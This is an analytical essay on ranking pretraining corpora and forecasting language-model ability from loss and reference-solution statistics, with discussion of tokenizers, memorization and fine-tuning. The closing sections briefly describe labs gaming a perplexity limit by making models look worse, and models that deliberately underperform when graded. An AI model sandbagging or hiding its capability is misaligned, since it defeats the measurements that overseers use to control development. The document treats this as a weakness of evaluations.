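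Every wrongly ordered pair counts equally, whether the two corpora are almost equally good or very different. The true order is also slightly uncertain. For some corpora, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds has a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. Averaging over seeds and benchmarks reduces this noise, but a perfect score would still depend partly on luck.

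The usual estimate of training cost, in arithmetic operations, is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The largest DataDecide models have 1.18 billion parameters by this count and read 100 billion tokens, which takes about $7.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The smallest have 3.7 million parameters and read 0.4 billion tokens, which takes about $8.9 \times 10^{15}$, or one eighty-thousandth as much.

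### What small models' benchmark scores can predict

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters gives a decision accuracy of about 0.8 using roughly 2% of the target compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it, which could in principle show that a corpus that looks worse at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones. None of the eight beat ranking models of one size with the same compute.

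Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer helped much more. Five benchmarks then reached a decision accuracy above 0.8 with 0.01% of the target compute. These included two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, on which the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for ranking corpora. The change didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks, where the rankings stayed close to chance. For larger models, within a factor of ten of the target compute, accuracy tended to become the better guide.

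### Ranking corpora with reference solutions

Patel and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to write step-by-step solutions to the OLMES questions, then computed their metrics for DataDecide models with 4 to 90 million parameters. The best metric, top-5 accuracy weighted toward common tokens, reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about one hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking the corpora by the small models' benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the target compute, about 10,000 times as much, to do as well.

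The model's small size may explain why common tokens are informative here. A model with 4 million parameters will rarely predict a technical term, whatever its training data, but it may have learned which ordinary words are likely to come next in an explanation. The metric may therefore partly measure how closely a corpus resembles explanatory prose. That is useful if such corpora also produce better large models, as they seem to on these benchmarks, but it could mislead a developer who wants a model for another purpose.

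A bigger concern is how a developer would know to use this metric. Patel and colleagues describe it as the best of their 80 metrics on DataDecide and mention no separate set of corpora for choosing it, so its score is probably somewhat too high. The same metric had a negative coefficient in the best three-metric formula for ranking 18 finished models, so success in one setting is a poor reason to trust a metric in another.

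The factor of 10,000 also depends on comparing the new metric with small models' accuracy, which is a weak baseline. The probability of the correct answer already worked well on several benchmarks at 0.01% of the target compute, only about ten times what the new metric needed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the first is for individual benchmarks and the second is for the average of ten.

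The estimate leaves out the compute needed to write the solutions. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 200 tokens for each of 30,000 questions. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, almost 100 times as many as training one of the smallest models. This is still only about 0.1% of one target run, and the same solutions work for every corpus. The method would still use very little compute, but when the candidate models are this small, writing the solutions could account for most of it.

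### rBridge's own results

Patel and colleagues compared their metric with rBridge, which weights a small model's loss by a stronger model's confidence. Their metric did better at almost every level of compute. They used their own reproduction of rBridge, with Llama-3.3-70B in place of GPT-4o.

Koh and colleagues had reported a decision accuracy of 80.8% for rBridge on the same 25 corpora. They averaged results over two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.85 for all ten. The other methods needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to match rBridge's decision accuracy. These methods included the probability of the correct answer, which makes the comparison more demanding than one with accuracy alone. The advantage was clearest for a 3.7-million-parameter model trained on 87 million tokens, for which ranking the corpora by accuracy was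 no better than chance.

When rBridge predicted larger models' scores from a 1-billion-parameter model, its average error over six benchmarks was 1.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Predictions from the small model's own benchmark scores were off by 3.7 and 19.8 points. Each test fitted a curve to four fifths of the checkpoints and used it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were therefore for points between known results, which is easier than forecasting the end of a run from its beginning.

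A stricter test used a curve fitted on one corpus to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a different corpus. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.3 | 44.6 |

The predictions ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of corpora, and the method was off by almost ten points on CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues suggest using very small models to discard the worst corpora and 1-billion-parameter models to choose among the rest. This seems sensible, because ranking the best corpora in the wrong order at the first stage does little harm if none of them is discarded.

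### Forecasting the metric itself

For an unfinished run, a developer needs to know how good the final checkpoint will be. HE-SNR can rank checkpoints that already exist, but a forecast also needs a rule for how a metric changes as training continues. Patel and colleagues use the power law

$$f(t) = a - b\,t^{-c}$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps. If $b$ and $c$ are positive, the metric rises toward a limit $a$, and $c$ determines how fast the remaining gap closes. With $c = 0.5$, for example, the gap halves each time training becomes four times as long. A metric with a limit of 0.80 that has reached 0.70 after 350,000 steps would reach 0.75 after 1.4 million.

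They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public checkpoints from throughout its training. For each of the six hard reasoning benchmarks in the 18-model experiment, they used checkpoints from the first 350,000 steps to choose a metric that was easy to extrapolate. They fitted a curve for each candidate metric to the first half of these checkpoints and picked the metric whose curve best predicted the second half. They then refitted that curve to all the early checkpoints and used it to forecast the metric at 1.3 million steps.

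The average error was 0.03 of the metric's range over training. This is small, but metrics usually change most at the start, so even a crude forecast can have a fairly low error by this measure. In the example above, the metric would have been 0.30 after 14,000 steps. Its range from there to 1.4 million steps would be 0.45, and a forecast of no change after 350,000 steps would have an error of only 0.11 by the same measure. The paper doesn't compare its curves with such a forecast.

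The researchers repeated the experiment during the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, using checkpoints up to step 22,000 to forecast the metric at step 40,000. They left out SuperGPQA because the model barely improved on it. They report an average error of 0.038, and 0.110 on the small AIME benchmark. The average appears to exclude AIME, because they describe the AIME error as about three times the average for the other four benchmarks. If so, the average for all five is about 0.052.

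The metrics were selected for smooth curves rather than agreement with benchmark scores, so a selected metric could be easy to forecast without being useful. To check this, Patel and colleagues compared the selected metrics with real accuracy across the post-training checkpoints. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.84 over the five benchmarks, with 0.91 on USACO and 0.83 on HMMT. This is reassuring, although the metrics and accuracy both tend to rise during training anyway. They report no similar check for the pretraining checkpoints on these hard benchmarks.

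### Forecasting accuracy

In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues predicted OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on the ten OLMES benchmarks. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and tested them on the final checkpoint at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. They compared three predictors: a proxy metric chosen separately for each benchmark, cross-entropy on web text, and the number of training steps as a measure of compute. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

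| Benchmark | Selected proxy metric | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top-5, uniform | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| WinoGrande | Top-2, inverse frequency | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Top-3, disagreement | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top-1, inverse frequency | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | Top-2, frequency | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| SocialIQA | Top-3, inverse frequency | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
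| ARC Easy | Top-3, probability | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | Reciprocal rank, probability | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | Top-5, entropy | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Top-1, entropy | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Reported mean | | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics had less than half the average error of either loss or compute, and their largest error was 6.9 points, compared with about 13 for the other two. But they were best on only five of the ten benchmarks, while loss was best on three and compute on two. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy metrics as comparable to the best predictor on the other five. That is fair for PIQA and BoolQ but not for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA. On ARC Easy, the proxy metrics were off by 4.9 points and loss by 0.1.

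Each error comes from a single held-out checkpoint, so luck matters a lot. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. An error of 0.0 is therefore partly a coincidence. The proxy beat loss on seven of the ten benchmarks and compute on seven. If two methods were equally good, each would have about a 17% chance of winning on at least seven.

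Nine of the ten selected metrics are top-k accuracies, which is some evidence that agreement with the reference matters more than the exact probabilities. But k and the weighting varied, and no two benchmarks got the same metric. The selection used only early checkpoints, not the later results being forecast. However, the proxy method had 80 candidate metrics per benchmark, while loss and compute each had one.

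This test may also be only partly a forecast, because it appears to use metric and loss values measured at the final checkpoint and convert them into accuracies. A developer at step 80,000 would have to forecast those values too, which would add error. Of the three predictors, only the number of steps is certain to be known in advance. The experiment that forecast metric values used other benchmarks and started from 350,000 steps, so neither experiment tests the whole process.

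The accuracy forecasts also provide little evidence about hard reasoning. Each question in the OLMES benchmarks has a fixed list of answers, and most of the benchmarks are easy enough for models with 1 billion parameters to make progress on. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their method can choose training data for reasoning tasks or forecast accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks.

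### A stronger version of the case for loss

Task loss is a better predictor than loss on web text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this measure, which is the negative log probability of a question's correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Like a proxy metric, task loss is specific to the task, but it requires only the correct answer, not a worked solution.

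They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and made predictions in two steps. The first predicts task loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and the second converts it into accuracy:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

The remaining letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The first formula describes diminishing returns from larger models and more data. The second is an S-shaped curve, because accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high and levels off once the model gets most questions right. In this formula, $k$ is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls.

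The targets were OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
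| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The predictions for both models were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the others. On the two ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted too high a loss, and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss, so the errors added up. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because accuracy on them didn't rise steadily with model size.

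The average errors for the two models were 3.8 and 4.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the proxy metrics on OLMo-3-7B. But predicting a large model from separate small ones and fitting a curve to the large model's own early checkpoints are different tasks. A fair comparison would test both task loss and the proxy metrics on the same OLMo-3-7B checkpoints. Without it, we can't tell how much of the proxy metrics' advantage comes from the worked solutions and how much from using a measure specific to the task.

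### When loss stops predicting accuracy

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a smooth, predictable trend with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend at all.

Patel and colleagues cite this as evidence that most such curves fail to extrapolate. This slightly overstates the result, because 39% is the share of tasks with a regular trend, and the analysis doesn't measure errors on held-out larger models. An irregular trend is still a good reason to distrust an extrapolation. The trends also depended on the experiment, as accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another.

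Lourie and colleagues' most worrying finding for choosing training data is that the text used to measure loss can change which corpus looks better. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another web corpus, looked equally good at HellaSwag for a given loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 looked much better. On the question-answering task CoQA, changing the text reversed which corpus looked better.

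Loss is more dependable when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This would make loss a good way to compare model designs, but it doesn't help with choosing a corpus, because the data changes. They expect choosing data to require different techniques.

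Their experiments also suggest a risk in ranking corpora with tiny models, which can be more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They trained models with many random combinations of these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. DataDecide used one standard rule to set the learning rate and batch size for each model size. If that rule suited some corpora better than others, the smallest models' ranking would partly reflect the settings. The high decision accuracies suggest that this wasn't a major problem on DataDecide, but it could matter more for corpora that differ more widely.

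### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki published the largest public record of loss at the frontier, which covers OpenAI's base models. Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. Loss on the sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Raschka takes the record as evidence that progress in pretraining has not leveled off.

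According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. This looks like a modest improvement for such a large change in ability, and the loss alone would not have been enough to predict new mathematics at 0.76.

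OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at the recent rate, going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months. The trend helps estimate when models will reach a given loss, but predicting what they will be able to do at that loss also requires knowing how loss relates to task performance. That relationship may change over time, because it is dependable only when the training data stays fixed, and OpenAI has probably changed its data considerably since GPT-3.5.

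Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures of progress. He also quotes a METR commentator who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure for deciding how fast AI development should go, but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Reference solutions could help relate loss to performance on particular tasks. A developer could run the same base models on worked solutions in mathematics, biology or software engineering and see in which fields the models' predictions agree more with the solutions as loss falls.

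## What distorts the statistics

A model's scores on a reference solution depend on its ability, but also on how it splits text into tokens, how well it predicts the writer's style, whether its training data included the solution and how its developer fine-tuned it. These other factors distort a ranking when they raise some models' scores more than others'.

### Different tokenizers

Suppose two models make identical predictions about a solution of 100 words and 600 characters. One has a token for every word, while the other splits each word into two tokens. Both rank 60 of the words first, with a probability of 0.8 each, and the other 40 fifth, with a probability of 0.1 each. The first token of each word can continue in only one way, so the second model predicts the second token with certainty.

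| Measure | One token per word | Two tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy per token | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Bits per character | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Mean rank | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The model with smaller tokens looks much better on three of the four measures because half of its tokens are trivial to predict. Bits per character corrects this for cross-entropy. A word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, so the logarithms add up to the same total however the tokenizer divides the word.

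Ranks don't combine this way. Suppose the next word has a 0.6 probability of starting with "re", followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and a 0.4 probability of starting with "un", which has only one possible ending. The "un" word is the most probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.06 for each "re" word. A model with whole-word tokens would rank it first, but a model that splits these words into two tokens would rank "un" second. Recovering the word's rank would require the probabilities of all the competing words, which a single pass over the reference doesn't provide. Top-k accuracy has the same problem because it depends on rank.

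Entropy comes closer to adding up across the pieces of a word, but only on average. In this example, the entropy over whole words is 2.05. The entropies of the two pieces add up to 0.67 if the reference contains the "un" word and 2.98 if it contains a "re" word. These sums average 2.05 only if the words appear as often as the model predicts, which may not be true in a reference solution the model didn't write.

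Tokenizers can also change which text is scored. Patel and colleagues score the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. If those tokens come from each candidate model's own tokenizer, a model averaging four characters per token is scored on the last 4,000 characters, and one averaging three is scored on the last 3,000. Starting the scored text at the same character for every model would avoid this. Weights based on token frequency also depend on the tokenizer, because a rare technical term may be one rare token for one model and three common tokens for another.

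### Scoring whole words

One partial remedy is to count a word as correct only if all its tokens rank first. In the table's example, both models would then score 60%. This removes the advantage of free tokens, but the "un" word would still count as a miss for one model and a hit for the other.

Code and formulas don't divide neatly into words, so an evaluator could instead split them only where all the candidates' tokenizers have a boundary. If one tokenizer splits 123456 into "123" and "456" and another into "12", "34" and "56", the whole number becomes a single unit. The units get longer as more tokenizers are compared, and longer units are more likely to be marked wrong because one wrong token makes the whole unit wrong. Calculating top-1 accuracy this way takes little extra compute, since it needs only the ranks from the original pass.

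*Ask a Local* (2025) detects hallucinations by comparing models' perplexities on whole words. It rescales each model's perplexities so that those on the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This calculation excludes up to five tokens at the start of the question because they often have unusually high perplexity. The same rescaling could help with reference solutions, provided that the model hasn't memorized the problem statement and the statement resembles the solution in style.

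### What bits per character leaves out

Bits per character gives identical predictions identical scores, but it doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. It uses bits per byte, which divides by the text's size in bytes instead of its number of characters. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The scores for two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

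The difference arises because tokenizers are built from data and turn common strings into single tokens, which makes ordinary text more probable before training starts. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can avoid this effect and also have two other desirable properties: giving identical predictions the same score, and giving the best expected score only to the true distribution.

Dividing by the byte count also biases comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a character in Khmer script typically takes three bytes, compared with one for a Latin letter. This doesn't affect how models rank on a single text, since the byte count is the same for all of them.

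Schaeffer and Koyejo tested how well the corrected score, bits per byte, predicts success. They used models from an earlier study that had trained the same 24-layer network with 85 tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. They computed bits per byte over each benchmark's problems and reference answers. Its Pearson correlation with the benchmark score was −0.30 on GSM8K (mathematics), −0.28 on HumanEval and −0.22 on MBPP (both programming), and 0.02 on BLiMP, a grammar test.

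These models were all similar in ability, and their benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs would by chance. If those ratios compare standard deviations, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.91. Noise does not explain the result on BLiMP well, though, because BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. Bits per character may still separate strong models from weak ones, as it did for the 31 models in the compression study, but it seems unreliable for comparing models of similar ability that use different tokenizers.

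Part of the explanation is that a correct answer's total cost includes more than choosing it. For a multiple-choice question, Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the cost into three parts:

$$-\log p(\text{answer}) = \underbrace{-\log P(\text{any option})}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\log P(\text{right option}\mid\text{any option})}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\log P(\text{exact text}\mid\text{right option})}_{\text{rendering}}$$

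Suppose these probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, which give losses of 4.61, 0.69 and 0.22. Raising the first probability to 0.1 lowers the total loss by 2.30, more than three times as much as a perfect decision would, without changing accuracy. Across 49 trained models, four benchmarks and two ways of presenting the options, the format loss always accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision loss did.

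### Style and method

A model's score on a worked solution includes the loss from predicting the writer's format and wording, which can be large. Nobody can calculate exactly how much of the score comes from this loss, because too many texts lead to the same result.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that two older models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat, had significantly lower perplexity on answers by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and the two models themselves than on people's answers to the same questions. This fits the lower losses that Koh and colleagues found on GPT-4o's reasoning. Neither result isolates the effect of style, because models may also spell out more steps than people do, which makes each step easier to predict.

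A terse reference solution can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a person writes "Expanding and simplifying gives n = 12", where the model would have taken four lines. The model may give "12" a probability of 0.05 here and 0.95 at the end of its own four lines. The token then adds 3.0 to the cross-entropy sum instead of 0.05, although the model can do the calculation. This especially understates the ability of reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer.

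A difference in method usually distorts an unweighted average less than unfamiliar wording does. Suppose a model can solve a problem either by induction or with a generating function, and starts with induction 90% of the time. If the reference uses a generating function, the token that reveals the method has a loss of 2.3 nats, and the remaining tokens may have no extra loss. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds only 0.002 to the average cross-entropy. If unfamiliar wording instead adds 1.0 at every tenth token, the average rises by 0.1, over 40 times as much. Giving more weight to uncertain positions reduces the effect of style where the model is confident of the wording, but increases the effect of a harmless difference in method.

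Using several reference solutions to each problem helps, and scoring each model by its lowest loss across them, rather than its average, might help too. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on the first method and 0.8 on the second, while another has 0.45 on both. The second model has the better average, but if models can choose their own method, the first may well be more likely to succeed. Scoring by lowest loss would rank the first model higher.

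Another option is to copy the solution, change one step to a plausible mistake, and measure how much more probability each model assigns to the correct step than to the mistake. The effects of style and tokenization would mostly cancel out, since both versions share them. This fits a conjecture by Schaeffer and Koyejo that, for models far from predicting text perfectly, intelligence is the ability to distinguish correct continuations from plausible wrong ones. However, someone has to write convincing mistakes.

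### Weak and mistaken experts

When a reference solution contains a mistake, a good model may score lower because it disagrees with the mistake. Suppose a solution has ten decisive tokens. A strong model predicts 80% of the correct ones and none of the mistaken ones, while a weak model predicts 60% of the correct ones and half of the mistaken ones. With no mistakes, the strong model leads by two tokens. Each mistake reduces its lead by 0.7 tokens, so it is still ahead with two mistakes but falls behind with three.

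Koh and colleagues gained little by removing solutions with wrong answers, possibly because a strong writer's occasional mistakes are too few to reverse a clear lead. Patel and colleagues did not establish how quickly the forecasts would get worse with weaker experts, and Wang and colleagues used only successful attempts.

When only final answers are available, having a model write the reasoning that connects each question to its answer seems a poor way to get reference solutions. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*. When the model saw the answer, only 16% of its chemistry responses had exactly one complete block of reasoning, compared with 88% when it saw the question alone. In translation, training a copy of the model on reasoning written this way lowered its score from 29.5 to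 6.0. They used the text for training, not for scoring other models.

### Memorized solutions

A model that saw a solution in training may predict it well from memory alone. Suppose Model A has a loss of 0.60 on new solutions and Model B has 0.50. If A has memorized 30% of the reference solutions and has a loss of 0.02 on those, its average loss falls to 0.43, and it looks like the better model.

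Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by showing models the first part of a benchmark problem and having them continue it. The table gives the share of problems for which the model reproduced the rest of the text exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
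| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Given only 60% of the text of each problem, a Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but 2.0% of those in the newly released LiveMathBench. This is hard to explain without memorization, since the missing text often contains information needed to solve the problem.

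The researchers used greedy decoding, so top-1 accuracy would be 100% wherever the model's continuation matched the original text exactly. However, they tested problem statements and only inferred that the training data also included solutions, partly because the model followed the recovered problems with coherent worked reasoning.

The test's results also depend on how much of each problem the model is given. With 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, the Qwen model completed five of the 30 exactly and the Llama model three, since some endings are easy to guess.

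New solutions to old problems keep a model from reciting the reference word for word, but it may still remember the answer. Patel and colleagues used model-written solutions, so this risk remains for their older benchmark problems. Contamination can also make a forecasting method look better than it is, because a model that has memorized a benchmark both scores higher and agrees more with the solutions. Two thirds of the 18 models in Patel and colleagues' experiment are built on Qwen base models, and Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in Qwen3.

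The safest check is to score solutions to newly written problems. Wu and colleagues made a clean test by generating 1,000 arithmetic expressions for each length from 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The Qwen models' accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, as we'd expect if they were calculating. On 10-step problems, the models typically gave correct answer tokens a probability of about 0.5, much lower than on MATH-500. This difference doesn't measure memorization, because the tasks are very different. A better comparison would use old and new problems of the same kind and difficulty.

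The forward pass also produces token predictions for the problem statement, which scoring normally discards but which can help detect memorization. If one candidate model predicts the second half of a published problem far better than the other candidates do, but has no such advantage on new problems, its scores on the published solutions may be inflated.

### Sharper predictions and narrow specialists

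If fine-tuning or reinforcement learning sharpens all of a model's predictions equally, evaluators can undo the effect by adjusting the temperature. They can find the temperature that minimizes each model's cross-entropy on separate solutions by the same writers, then use it when comparing the models. For example, if training had doubled all of a model's logits, a temperature of 2 would restore the original distribution. But a single temperature can't correct a model that has become overconfident only about certain subjects or formats.

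Training can also improve the statistics on one task while damaging the model elsewhere. In an experiment reported in September 2026, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and answers that included no reasoning. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter; LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters; and layer-selective tuning, which updates only 20 of the model's layers.

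They then had the resulting specialists predict the correct answers to 2,000 unseen samples, again without reasoning text. The fully fine-tuned model had a top-1 accuracy of 94%, a mean probability of 0.92 and a mean rank of 1.73. The other two had top-1 accuracies of about 85%, mean probabilities of 0.83 to 0.84 and mean ranks of about 10 to 12.

Finally, each specialist wrote reasoning and answers for chemistry questions. The researchers kept the complete responses with correct answers. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student, on the same number of responses from each specialist. The table gives benchmark scores in percent, and its last column covers general reasoning, mathematics and coding.

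| Model | Trained chemistry tasks | Other chemistry | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, specialist | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| LoRA, specialist | 28.6 | 60.4 | 42.7 |
| LoRA, student | 29.8 | 59.3 | 34.9 |
| Layer-selective, specialist | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Layer-selective, student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

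On the trained tasks, the token statistics correctly ranked the best model first by a wide margin. They did not show that the same model had become worse at everything else, or that its student model would be even worse. Tu and colleagues attribute the very high probabilities to overfitting and rote memorization. That seems too strong, and narrow specialization describes the results better, because the samples were new and the model also did best on the benchmark's official test.

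The fully fine-tuned model had also nearly stopped reasoning in the usual way. Only 8.9% of its responses had a single complete block of reasoning, and those blocks averaged 233 words, compared with 2,476 for the original model. A test that scores only answers can't detect this change. Evaluators who care about more than one narrow task should score full worked solutions, include some from neighbouring subjects and read a few of the model's own answers.

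Developers can limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving away from its original predictions. In the same study, increasing the strength of this penalty from 0.05 to 0.5 raised the specialist's score on other subjects from 30.0% to 36.1% but lowered its score on the trained tasks from 39.4% to 22.4%.

### When a lab optimizes the metric

Choosing the model with the best score favors models whose scores are too high because of random error. If a lab compared models trained on 25 equally good corpora, the winner's score would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. The lab would lose nothing by choosing that corpus, but it would expect too much of the final model. When the corpora do differ in quality, a large enough error can make the lab choose a worse one.

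Training a model to raise the metric is riskier. A lab could fine-tune on more text by the same writers, which would teach the model their stock phrases along with any useful methods. It could also raise top-1 accuracy per token by adopting a tokenizer with smaller pieces, as in the 100-word example. Keeping the reference solutions secret prevents a lab from training on them directly, but it doesn't prevent either of these tactics. Changing the writers periodically, measuring text in the same units for every model and grading some answers the models generate would make these tactics less effective.

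The incentives reverse if labs use the metric as a limit. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which labs would commit not to cross a given perplexity level until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A lab near the limit would benefit from a model that looked worse than it was, or from improvements the metric doesn't capture.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of those other improvements. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result also held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

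Finished models' scores on reference solutions would reflect post-training, but a lab could still influence them. Raising the temperature would worsen the cross-entropy of a confident, accurate model. Training the model to prefer unusual wording would also worsen the ranks it gives reference tokens, perhaps without making it less able to solve the problems. An outside evaluator could make such influence harder by choosing new solutions for each test and comparing the scores with the model's graded answers.

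Graded answers are a weaker check if a model refuses or deliberately underperforms when generating, and Patel and colleagues report no test of their statistics on such models.
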